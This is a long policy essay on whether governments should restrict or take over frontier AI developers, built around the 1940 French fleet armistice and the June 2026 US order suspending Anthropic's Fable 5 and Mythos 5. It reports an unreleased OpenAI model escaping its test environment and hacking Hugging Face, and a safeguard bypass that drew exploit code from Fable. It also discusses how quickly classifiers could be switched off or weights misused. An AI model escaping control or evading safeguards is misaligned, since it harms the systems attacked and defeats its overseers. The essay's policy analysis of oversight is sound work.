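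Another developer is likely to match a restricted AI capability within months, whereas France could not count on anyone to build Germany's enemies an equivalent fleet that quickly. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that models with downloadable weights trail the best closed models in cybersecurity by six to seven months. If that gap holds, a hacking ability that a government removes from a leading model today will be available in a downloadable one in about half a year. A press article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu describes officials and industry leaders debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 for this reason.

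Other closed models may arrive even sooner. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with the most advanced models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). An order that bound only one of them would send its customers to the other two. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese open-weight models become more attractive to buyers who want a dependable supply as Washington claims more discretion over American models.

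Rivals limit how much a government should sacrifice for either restriction or takeover, but they are not a reason to choose one over the other, because neither measure reaches a model that someone else has already published. Six or seven months may still be valuable if defenders use the time to repair their software.

Developers' conduct in 2026 suggests that they also think their alternatives to an agreement are poor. Leicht reports that officials stopped Anthropic from widening access to Mythos, a model capable of hacking, and told OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 models for a while. Both companies complied, although Leicht thinks the government had no clear legal authority to insist. He attributes their compliance partly to fear of something worse and partly to their own alarm about what they had built. Anthropic has been unusually concerned with security since its founding, so another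 developer might have resisted more.

The fear that the owner will flee, which was Germany's main reason for moderation, is therefore a fairly weak reason to be lenient with an American developer. If restriction is still the better choice, the stronger reason is that a takeover could ruin what the government seizes.

### The case for taking over

Under a restriction, the developer keeps the weights and the people who know how to undo the change. The government must therefore check compliance for as long as the danger lasts, and one missed copy of the weights can defeat the restriction. A takeover puts the weights and the people who handle them under a single authority, so nobody has to negotiate access to a data centre or wonder which version of a model the inspectors have tested.

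A single authority could also decide faster. When the US government restricted Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June 2026, cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised the decision, and nobody had clear authority to make it, according to The Cairo Review. In a faster-moving emergency, such confusion could do more harm than a few weeks of lost sales.

Security of the weights may be the best argument for taking over the developer. Leicht writes that an intelligence official would ask a private company whether a customer could get around the safeguards, whether a competitor could copy the model's abilities by training on its answers, and whether someone could steal the weights from the company's data centres. An honest company can reply only that such attacks would be difficult or would take time, and officials are unlikely to find this good enough. A state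 could move the model into guarded facilities, vet everyone who handles it and stop selling access. A company cannot easily stop selling access, because it needs the revenue to pay for its data centres.

Recent incidents make it harder to rely on a company's word. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model, working with one of the company's GPT models, got out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking ability. A letter to Senate leaders published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) complains that AI companies have disclosed too little about cases in which they lost control of unreleased models. Its signatories, who include consumer groups and AI safety organisations, ask for binding standards and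 compulsory independent audits, but not for nationalisation. Their complaint supports a takeover only if audits would fail, and no government has yet properly tried compulsory audits of this kind.

Explicit proposals for nationalisation remain rare. The Cairo Review cites a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence, and treats it as an early sign of contingency planning. It also notes President Trump's interest in the government owning shares in the leading developers, after it took a stake in the chipmaker Intel. A minority stake would give the government money and perhaps a voice on the board, but would not by itself secure the model weights.

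The same essay names four developments that could bring a takeover closer:

- a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold;
- a major advance that officials learn of too late;
- military dependence on a company's models;
- a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

Only the first two are mainly about safety. A government acting on the other two would be trying to gain or keep a capability, so an order to remove a capability would not give it what it wants.

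### The case against, and the Pentagon dispute

A takeover moves the dangerous capability to a new owner without removing it. Officials who seized a hacking model because it was too dangerous for a company would then have the model themselves, along with reasons to use it. Article 8 dealt with this problem, though unconvincingly, by having Germany declare that it would not use the ships, but a takeover doesn't require any such declaration.

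The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 shows how strongly a government can want to use a model. The government already used Anthropic's models in classified systems, and the company supported lawful national security uses except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would not accept a supplier's veto over uses it considered lawful. It threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages defence contractors from using a company's products. Anthropic sued. Neither side took its most extreme option, which was seizing the weights for the government and trying to move abroad for the company.

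Here the government was trying to remove a company's restrictions, the reverse of an order like Article 8. The dispute is therefore poor evidence of how a developer would respond to such an order, but good evidence of what the government might do with a model it owned. Nor did the quarrel cut the state off from Anthropic's technology for long. The Cairo Review mentions reports in early June that the National Security Agency, which defends US government networks and spies on foreign ones, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. If these reports are right, the government got much of the benefit of the capability without owning the company, which weakens one argument for a takeover. The Cairo Review draws a more worrying lesson, that once a model becomes indispensable to the military, the state will be less and less willing to tolerate a private company's veto.

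Other governments would notice the change of owner. A Chinese official assessing a nationalised American developer would be in much the same position as Churchill assessing the armistice, but with even less reassurance, because the US government would have openly taken control of the capability. According to the Cairo Review, closer ties between the state and the developers would leave both countries feeling less secure and push each government to tighten control of its own companies.

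China also offers some evidence on whether taking over an AI developer damages it. Beijing can put far more pressure on private companies than Washington can, through registration rules, procurement, access to computing power and direct party influence. If legal obstacles were the main reason to avoid nationalisation, one would expect China to have nationalised its AI developers already. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing prefers to steer them because a nationalised laboratory could lose its best researchers and start serving the bureaucracy instead of improving its models. Chinese policy documents fit this explanation, since they stress pay, attracting talent and support for private firms. But Beijing may also hold back because it already has enough control and would gain little from owning the companies.

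Leicht is more concerned about concentrated power. After the Hugging Face incident, two outside organisations, Redwood Research and METR, examined what had gone wrong at OpenAI. In a nationalised or classified programme, an intelligence agency with less expertise might do this work in secret, and outsiders would lose the chance to correct mistakes. Leicht thinks that people worried about safety and people who want AI to spread quickly should both oppose this. The argument also applies to secretive restrictions, which much of his essay is about. But a restricted developer is still outside the government, knows how its model works and can object in public.

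A takeover also might not produce unity of command. The Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies want different things from AI models, and a takeover would bring their disagreements inside one organisation without resolving them. The security argument for a takeover is stronger, because a state facility would probably protect model weights better than a commercial data centre. But a government can get part of that benefit by requiring stricter security as a condition of leaving the company in private hands.

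If a government wants only to deny one capability to dangerous users, restriction looks like the better first choice, provided someone can verify compliance. Takeover becomes more attractive if inspectors cannot tell whether the capability is gone, if the company repeatedly deceives them, or if the weights are so dangerous that no company could protect them adequately.

### Powers to take and powers to restrict

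American law gives the government little power to take over an AI developer. The closest it comes is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other business and direct how the company uses materials and facilities. Until the Pentagon dispute, the act's best-known use in AI was a modest requirement in President Biden's 2023 executive order that developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. Taking ownership would be much harder. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize private steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The government would also have to compensate the owners, and for a leading AI developer the sum would be enormous.

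Existing powers to restrict go further. The US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to take two Anthropic models off the market for almost three weeks. In Europe, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where "necessary and appropriate". A company that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European power has a low threshold and does not depend on an emergency. But it applies to what a company places on the European market, so an American developer could comply and keep using the same model at home.

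Members of Congress spent the second half of 2026 trying to write more suitable legislation. None of their proposals had become law by late November.

| Proposal | What would trigger an order | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Kill Switch Act*, House bill, July | An incident outside testing: at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended conduct; interference with a shutdown; concealment from monitoring; loss of control | Secretary of Homeland Security |
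| *The FRONTIER Act*, House bill, July | Imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Secretary of Commerce |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September | A model judged unsafe; details unsettled | The government; details unsettled |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
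| SAFE AI Act outline, November | "Serious and immediate danger" | Not stated in the sponsors' announcement |

The first bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. It would require large developers to maintain the means to shut a model down. The department would also have to consider requiring less drastic measures, including "disabling or restricting a capability". An emergency order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and the developer would have to preserve the weights. Like the French clause, such an order would stop the dangerous activity but leave the asset with its owner. Ignoring an order could cost the developer $20 million a day.

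However, the triggers mostly cover a model that misbehaves, whereas Article 8 dealt with ships that would have done exactly what their crews told them. A model that follows instructions to help a criminal break into a hospital's computers might never meet the definition, or might meet it only after the damage. The exemption for testing creates another difficulty, because the bill counts testing as "red-teaming" only in a controlled environment. The Hugging Face attack, only days before the bill, began in an internal evaluation, but the model had left its environment. Lawyers could argue about whether that attack would have triggered the bill.

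*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), also before the U.S. House of Representatives, comes closer to Article 8. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, proposed on 23 July. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict all or part of a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could limit an order to particular users, purposes or means of access, or to times when certain safeguards were missing. An order would also cover modified versions of the model unless it exempted them, so the developer could not avoid it by slightly retraining and renaming the model.

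The bill also limits the government. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could then go to court. Every order would state what the developer must do to have it lifted. No other federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

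That last provision would give a developer a promise it could enforce in court, which France never had. The protection would still be incomplete, because officials could use export controls or the Defense Production Act on a different ground, such as foreign policy or military supply.

Two posts on the forum LessWrong criticise the bill for doing too little. *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that it would let the government see a lot but act only on large events. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the official responsible for most of the work appears only in one line of the definitions. The second complaint may matter more, because an understaffed office could not judge whether a risk was imminent or check whether a developer had obeyed.

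Anthropic's draft bill uses nearly the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act but would involve a judge earlier. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), following Politico, reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model, and that no other department or agency could do so. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Prior approval by a judge protects a company better than a later appeal, but it is slower. Anthropic would be subject to the law and had lost two models to an export-control order four months earlier, so it has an obvious interest in these limits on the government, though that does not make them wrong.

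The Senate draft is harder to assess because the negotiators had published no text when Stan described it in mid-September. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a requirement that developers design against catastrophic risks and a power to block the release of unsafe models. A company could challenge a decision in federal court. A power over release alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the developer could still have used the model internally.

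In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another House bill, the SAFE AI Act. According to their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would include civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models. It would also let states adopt stronger rules, whereas the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override some state laws. The sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

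The emergency powers in these proposals are a limited basis for an order like Article 8 because they depend on an imminent threat. The French clause was meant to last until a peace treaty, and it applied whether or not anyone was about to use the ships. Similarly, a model that is very good at finding software flaws may remain dangerous for months without any particular attack being imminent. The FRONTIER Act could cover such a model only if officials renewed the order every 90 days and interpreted "imminent" broadly each time. Until Congress passes something better, the American government's main tested tool is the export-control law it used in June 2026.

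## Writing the restriction order, with the US order of June 2026 as the example

The letter that the US Commerce Department sent to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 is the closest thing so far to an Article 8 for AI. It took two models off the market for almost three weeks, but Anthropic kept its weights, staff and the rest of its business. The letter lacked most of the clauses a lasting restriction would need, so its gaps are a good guide to what a better order should contain.

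### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos, which had fewer, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic considers Mythos better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Because the two share a model, only Fable's safeguards kept this ability from the public.

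By 12 June the government knew that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around those safeguards. They had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Accounts of what followed differ. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side through David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. Sacks likened the result to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

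In a letter that arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

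Under the order's terms, Americans could have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, in the AI newsletter Transformer, argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted Americans to lose access too. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* similarly suggests that the government singled out foreign nationals mainly because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. In Sacks's account, the government asked Anthropic to withdraw the model altogether, which supports this reading because a government worried only about foreigners would not have needed to.

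### How the government lifted it

After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It let Anthropic give Mythos to its own foreign employees, and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed blocked. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the list "at any time".

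The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable was available worldwide again the next day, but Mythos was at first available only to the approved American organisations. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for its other partners, so some restriction continued informally after the formal controls ended.

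In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new safeguard classifier to block the technique Amazon had found, at the cost of refusing more harmless coding requests. It also gave the government four undertakings:

- to give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them, with Anthropic staff to help with the testing;
- to report significant bypasses quickly and share the new safeguards it builds in response;
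- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research;
- to work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for all frontier developers.

None of this removed the hacking ability from the underlying model. The government gained closer supervision and a better filter, which is more like putting an inspector on the quay than taking the guns off the ship.

The bypass probably did not justify the order. Anthropic tested the same tasks on older and weaker models, including some from other companies. Several found the same flaws as Fable, and every model tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and its first statement had not mentioned the exploit code. But Anthropic named the models, so others could repeat the test. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for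 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, either Lutnick acted against the view of the department's experts or the government knew something it has not disclosed.

### The legal objections and the question of motive

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had often sent such letters about semiconductor exports to China, but never one this broad. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cites two legal grounds: a statute that allows interim controls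 on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that may end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The main objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an export, because the weights stay on the company's machines. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department itself said that remote use of software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

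Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the reply that access might eventually give away the technology, because a foreign laboratory could send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers (distillation). The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the export rules already tolerate a similar risk with ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs does not count as an export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

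The order was also much broader than the regulation behind it. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government factual grounds for concern about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework plausible on its face. In Rozenshtein's view, weights fit the export rules best, but some answers might also count as controlled technology if they help someone develop or use tools for cyberattacks. Customers never receive the weights, though, so a control on weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, and the Harvard essay points out that Lutnick's letter named the models, not particular answers. The government's legal case was therefore strongest for restricting the foreign researchers whose help it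 needed to repair the safeguards, and much weaker for restricting the foreign customers it was worried about.

No court settled the question while the order was in force. Anthropic chose to negotiate. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the case was still pending when the department lifted the controls a week later.

The government said it issued the order because spreading the model would be dangerous. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). He declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had first complained to the White House. Critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic over its dispute with the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fed this suspicion by celebrating the order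 as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with the company. Rozenshtein also mentions reports that officials had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. Still, the Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes the administration, allows in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

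### GPT-5.6, restricted by request

The treatment of OpenAI weakens the theory that the government was only pursuing a grudge. On 26 June OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models, but at the government's request released them only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* cites a report that the administration would approve customers case by case. OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others who need them. It complied because it thought doing so was the surest route to a general release, which the administration approved on 8 July.

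OpenAI received a request before its release, whereas Anthropic received an order after its release. Anthropic's earlier refusal of a request, if Sacks is right that there was one, may explain the difference. The OpenAI restriction was less disruptive because customers lost nothing they already relied on. But there was no order for a court to review, and OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route. The president's executive order of 2 June had set up that route and expressly disclaimed any compulsory licensing of new models.

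### What the order should contain

A workable order needs at least eight clauses. Article 8 and its companion articles included most of them, though in vague terms, while the June letter omitted several.

| Clause | Armistice of June 1940 | US order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and how to measure it | The fleet's ability to fight, with "disarm" undefined | None named; the order listed two models |
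| Threshold | None; it applied to nearly all warships | None stated |
| Who is covered | The navy, with crew numbers left open | All foreign nationals, including Anthropic's staff |
| Exempted users | Ships protecting the colonial empire | None at first; over 100 institutions after two weeks |
| Use by the government | Germany declared that it did not intend to use the ships, with two exceptions | No promise; agencies were among the exempted users |
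| Notice period | No deadline for the fleet | None; immediate effect |
| Conditions for lifting | A peace treaty | None; "until further notice" |
| Appeal | None; France could only present its wishes | Licence applications, but no hearing |

### Naming the capability and setting the threshold

If an order names only a model, the developer cannot tell from it what to repair. After the June 2026 order, Anthropic had to work out from conversations and a report by another company which behaviour had alarmed the government. The order also did not restrict the other models that, according to Anthropic's tests, could do the same thing.

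A better clause would name a task, the test conditions and the level of success that triggers the restriction. OpenAI, for example, reports that it tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could attack the Chromium and Firefox web browsers on its own. Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working one, so OpenAI judged it to be below the critical level in its internal safety rules. A government could write a similar test into an order, such as "produces a complete working attack on a current browser without human help". The order would also have to specify how many attempts the model gets and how much computing power it may use, because a model that fails in ten attempts may succeed in a thousand.

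The threshold can be absolute, or relative to what other tools already offer. Anthropic is developing a draft scale for rating bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The first of its four criteria is how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker models. By that criterion, the June bypass would probably have scored very low. A relative threshold avoids pointless restrictions, but it loosens as rivals and downloadable models catch up. An order could lapse after some months because the capability had become common, even though it was as dangerous as before. Letting it lapse may be right if the restriction no longer protects anyone, but officials should decide that openly.

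The order needs a second threshold, for how well the safeguards must work. Anthropic says that no developer can currently make a model that resists every bypass. If a single narrow bypass is enough for a recall, as it apparently was in June, no powerful model could stay on sale for long. The clause might instead give the developer a fixed time to repair a narrow bypass, and require immediate suspension only for a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

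The government may already have a threshold. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* says the executive order told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* considers this a stronger basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order provided. But the accompanying framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to do badly on them, but it is harder to see why the threshold should be secret. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish a control with technical parameters, so that all developers know what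 concerns the government.

### Why not limit general capability instead?

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit, on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The suggested measure was perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had recommended a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

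Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage one word (or piece of a word) at a time and records the probability *p* it gave to each word that came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, the same as guessing among eight equally likely words. A better model that gives each correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Pachocki argues that training better predictors drives most of the progress in AI, so tracking perplexity is central to understanding how fast AI is advancing.

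Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures, offered to work on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which the model learns to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as an assistant. A limit on loss would therefore miss much of what makes a model capable. It could also push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, for example by stopping the first stage of training just short of the limit and making up the difference in the second.

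A perplexity limit would not work for an order like Article 8 because it could not distinguish Fable from Mythos. They share an underlying model, so measuring its loss before reinforcement learning would give the same figure for both, although the public could safely use one and the government thought the other fit only for approved partners. Such a limit resembles a cap on a navy's total tonnage, which restrains the navy's growth but doesn't disarm any particular ship. A perplexity limit would also hold back a model's abilities in medicine and mathematics along with hacking.

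Both companies offered perplexity as a way to slow the whole field until people understand the models better, not to remove a single capability. The advantage of a general limit for that purpose is that it might restrain a dangerous ability nobody has thought to test for, whereas a test for hacking finds only hacking. A government could use both, but a developer can learn what to disarm only from the capability test.

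### Staff, exempted users and the government itself

The June order defined its targets by nationality, which Anthropic could not check. An order should use categories that the developer can observe, such as verified accounts, named organisations or types of request, or give the developer time to start collecting the information. Otherwise the developer has to shut everyone out to be sure of complying. An order should also bind the companies that host the model. Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Fable through their cloud services.

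The order should treat the developer's own staff separately. A foreign researcher repairing a safeguard needs access to the unrestricted model, because nobody can test a filter without seeing what it blocks. Lutnick's first letter barred such researchers, and his second readmitted them two weeks later. The repairs presumably went ahead without them in the meantime. The Admiralty nearly made a similar mistake at Alexandria when it ordered key French sailors off their ships in the middle of the disarmament. A better clause would let a named group of vetted employees use the full model for safety work, whatever their nationality, and require the developer to log what they do.

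Exempting outside users is harder to get right, because the people with the best reason to use a hacking model are often those who defend hospitals, banks and power grids against hackers. The think tank CEPA argues that the June order hurt these defenders, who had no warning or transition period. But each exempted organisation is another place the capability could leak from. For illustration, if each of 100 organisations independently had a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Semafor reports that the government had already worried that one of Anthropic's partners, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too closely linked to China.

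The June list also left room for favouritism, because the government did not publish criteria for joining it. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that gives a new model to one party's national committee before an election but not to the other's. Nothing in Lutnick's letters would have prevented this. Published criteria, such as responsibility for critical infrastructure and a minimum standard of security, would make such abuse easier to challenge. They would also help allied governments, some of which complained of depending on decisions made in Washington.

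The order should then specify whether the government may use the capability itself. A promise not to use it would reassure rival states and give the developer more reason to cooperate, because the government could not then use the order to acquire a weapon. But it would also deprive the government of a good tool for finding flaws in its own networks. The June order contained no such promise, and two weeks later government agencies were on the list of approved users.

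Article 8 made exceptions for coastal guard and minesweeping, and Germany went on to requisition 77 French vessels. An exception for "defensive use" of an AI model could stretch in the same way, because finding a flaw to repair takes much the same work as finding one to exploit. A tighter exception would let the government scan only systems it owns or whose owners have agreed, and would have the developer run the model and keep the records. Intelligence agencies would probably resist showing those records to anyone. If so, the government should leave out the promise to use the model only for defense, because a rival may not trust a promise nobody can check, just as Churchill did not trust Germany's.

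### Notice, lifting and appeal

Immediate effect is easiest to justify for the weights. If a developer's employees learn on Monday that an order will apply from Friday, anyone who wants to make a copy has four days to do it. Customers cannot copy the weights, so giving them notice carries less risk, though some might use the time for attacks they had been planning. An order could therefore freeze all copying and movement of the weights immediately but give ordinary customers a few days to switch to another model, unless officials have evidence of a planned attack. In June, Anthropic's customers lost the models within hours, on a Friday evening, because of a bypass. Anthropic's tests suggest that the bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere.

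A restriction order should set conditions for its removal that the developer can meet. While the June order was in force, an unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were better protected. Anthropic could not bring that about, however good its safeguards became. In the end, the government lifted the order after Anthropic improved its classifier and gave its undertakings, although Axios found it unclear exactly how these resolved the government's concerns. A better order would name the test, the tester and a deadline for the government's decision, and would expire unless officials renewed it. France had no such protection, because Article 8 was to last until a peace treaty was concluded, and none ever was.

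An appeal must be quick to be of much use. The June order lasted eighteen days, less time than most lawsuits take to get started. It also bypassed the usual checks inside the government, since Kessler told Congress that such letters do not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments. Members of Congress complained about the new use of export controls within a week, in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), but their letter could not suspend the order. The Center for American Progress wants compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule a restriction. Some bills before Congress would provide hearings or require a judge's approval.

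A developer may also choose not to use its right of appeal. If it needs the government's goodwill for its next model, it has good reason not to sue over the current one, which may be why a customer brought the June case. If an independent reviewer automatically examined every order within a week or so, the developer would not have to decide whether to sue. The restriction should normally stay in force during the review, since a model released by mistake can do harm that a later ruling can't undo. But the government should have to give its reasons in writing, with any secret part going to the reviewer.

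### How fast the capability could come back

These clauses will not protect anyone if the developer can restore the capability before the government can stop it. Suppose the owner starts restoring it at time zero and needs a time *R*, the restoration time, to finish. The inspector notices after a detection time *D*, and the government then needs a response time *A* to stop the work. The restriction holds only if

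*D* + *A* < *R*.

If the left side is larger, someone can use the capability for a period of *D* + *A* − *R* before the government ends it.

In 1940 the British estimated that Germany could bring a captured French battleship into efficient use in about two months, or 60 days. Britain attacked at Mers-el-Kébir six days after deciding to use force. If it could always respond that fast, it needed to learn of a German seizure within 54 days, which seems quite achievable because battleships are hard to hide. The secret British standard, which would have kept the ships out of service for at least a year, would have allowed 359 days for detection.

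By this calculation, Britain could have waited. The calculation is weakest on response time, because the six days applied to ships anchored in Algeria, where a British squadron could reach them. German aircraft and coastal guns might have put the same ships out of reach in Toulon or Brest. No restoration time is long enough if there is no effective response, which may help explain why Britain attacked while it still could. At Alexandria the French ships needed six to eight hours to raise steam, but Admiral Cunningham could see them doing it and had a fleet in the same harbour, so the restriction held.

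Suppose a developer can switch off a safeguard classifier in ten minutes. An inspector who reviews the records once a day may take up to 24 hours to notice. Suppose the government then needs three hours to get the model shut down, which is roughly in line with June, when Anthropic withdrew its models within hours of the letter. The capability could then be available for almost 27 hours. Inspecting more often would not solve the problem, because a three-hour response is too slow even if the inspector notices at once. Either the machinery would have to stop the model automatically when the classifier goes missing, or the developer would have to change the model itself so that the ability takes weeks to rebuild.

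Restoration time also depends on who is trying to restore the capability. A customer cannot switch off the classifier and must find a bypass. For Fable, this took no more than three days from release, though the result was narrow. A thief who steals the weights has no classifier to get past. An order should therefore set separate minimum restoration times for customers, thieves and the developer's own staff. For example, if inspectors visit the developer weekly and the government needs a day to respond, the staff should need more than eight days to restore the capability.

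## Ways to remove a capability from a model or from its users

A developer can comply with a restriction order by limiting who uses the model, filtering its inputs and outputs, or changing the model itself. Limits on users can take effect within hours, and the developer can lift them just as fast. Changes to the weights can last much longer, but they cost more and have so far worked better for removing knowledge than for removing skills such as hacking.

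### Limiting who has access

The simplest method is an access list. The developer checks customers' identities, lets approved accounts use the unrestricted model and turns everyone else away. Mythos 5 worked this way for cyber defenders, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) also announced plans to let some biologists use the model with the biology safeguards lifted and the cyber safeguards still on. An access list can therefore cover a single capability, which suits an order that forbids only one.

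Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next versions of both models, describes two verification programmes, one for security professionals and one for life scientists. At the time, only certain American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. A hospital's security team in Canada may need the model as much as one in Ohio, but it could use only the public version.

An access list leaves the weights unchanged. The developer's staff can add an account in minutes, and a thief who copies the weights needs no account. Approved customers can also misuse their access or have it stolen. At launch Anthropic kept records of all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to catch such misuse. It has since let eligible business customers opt out while it builds a system that stores the records with the customer.

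### Safeguard classifiers and Fable 5

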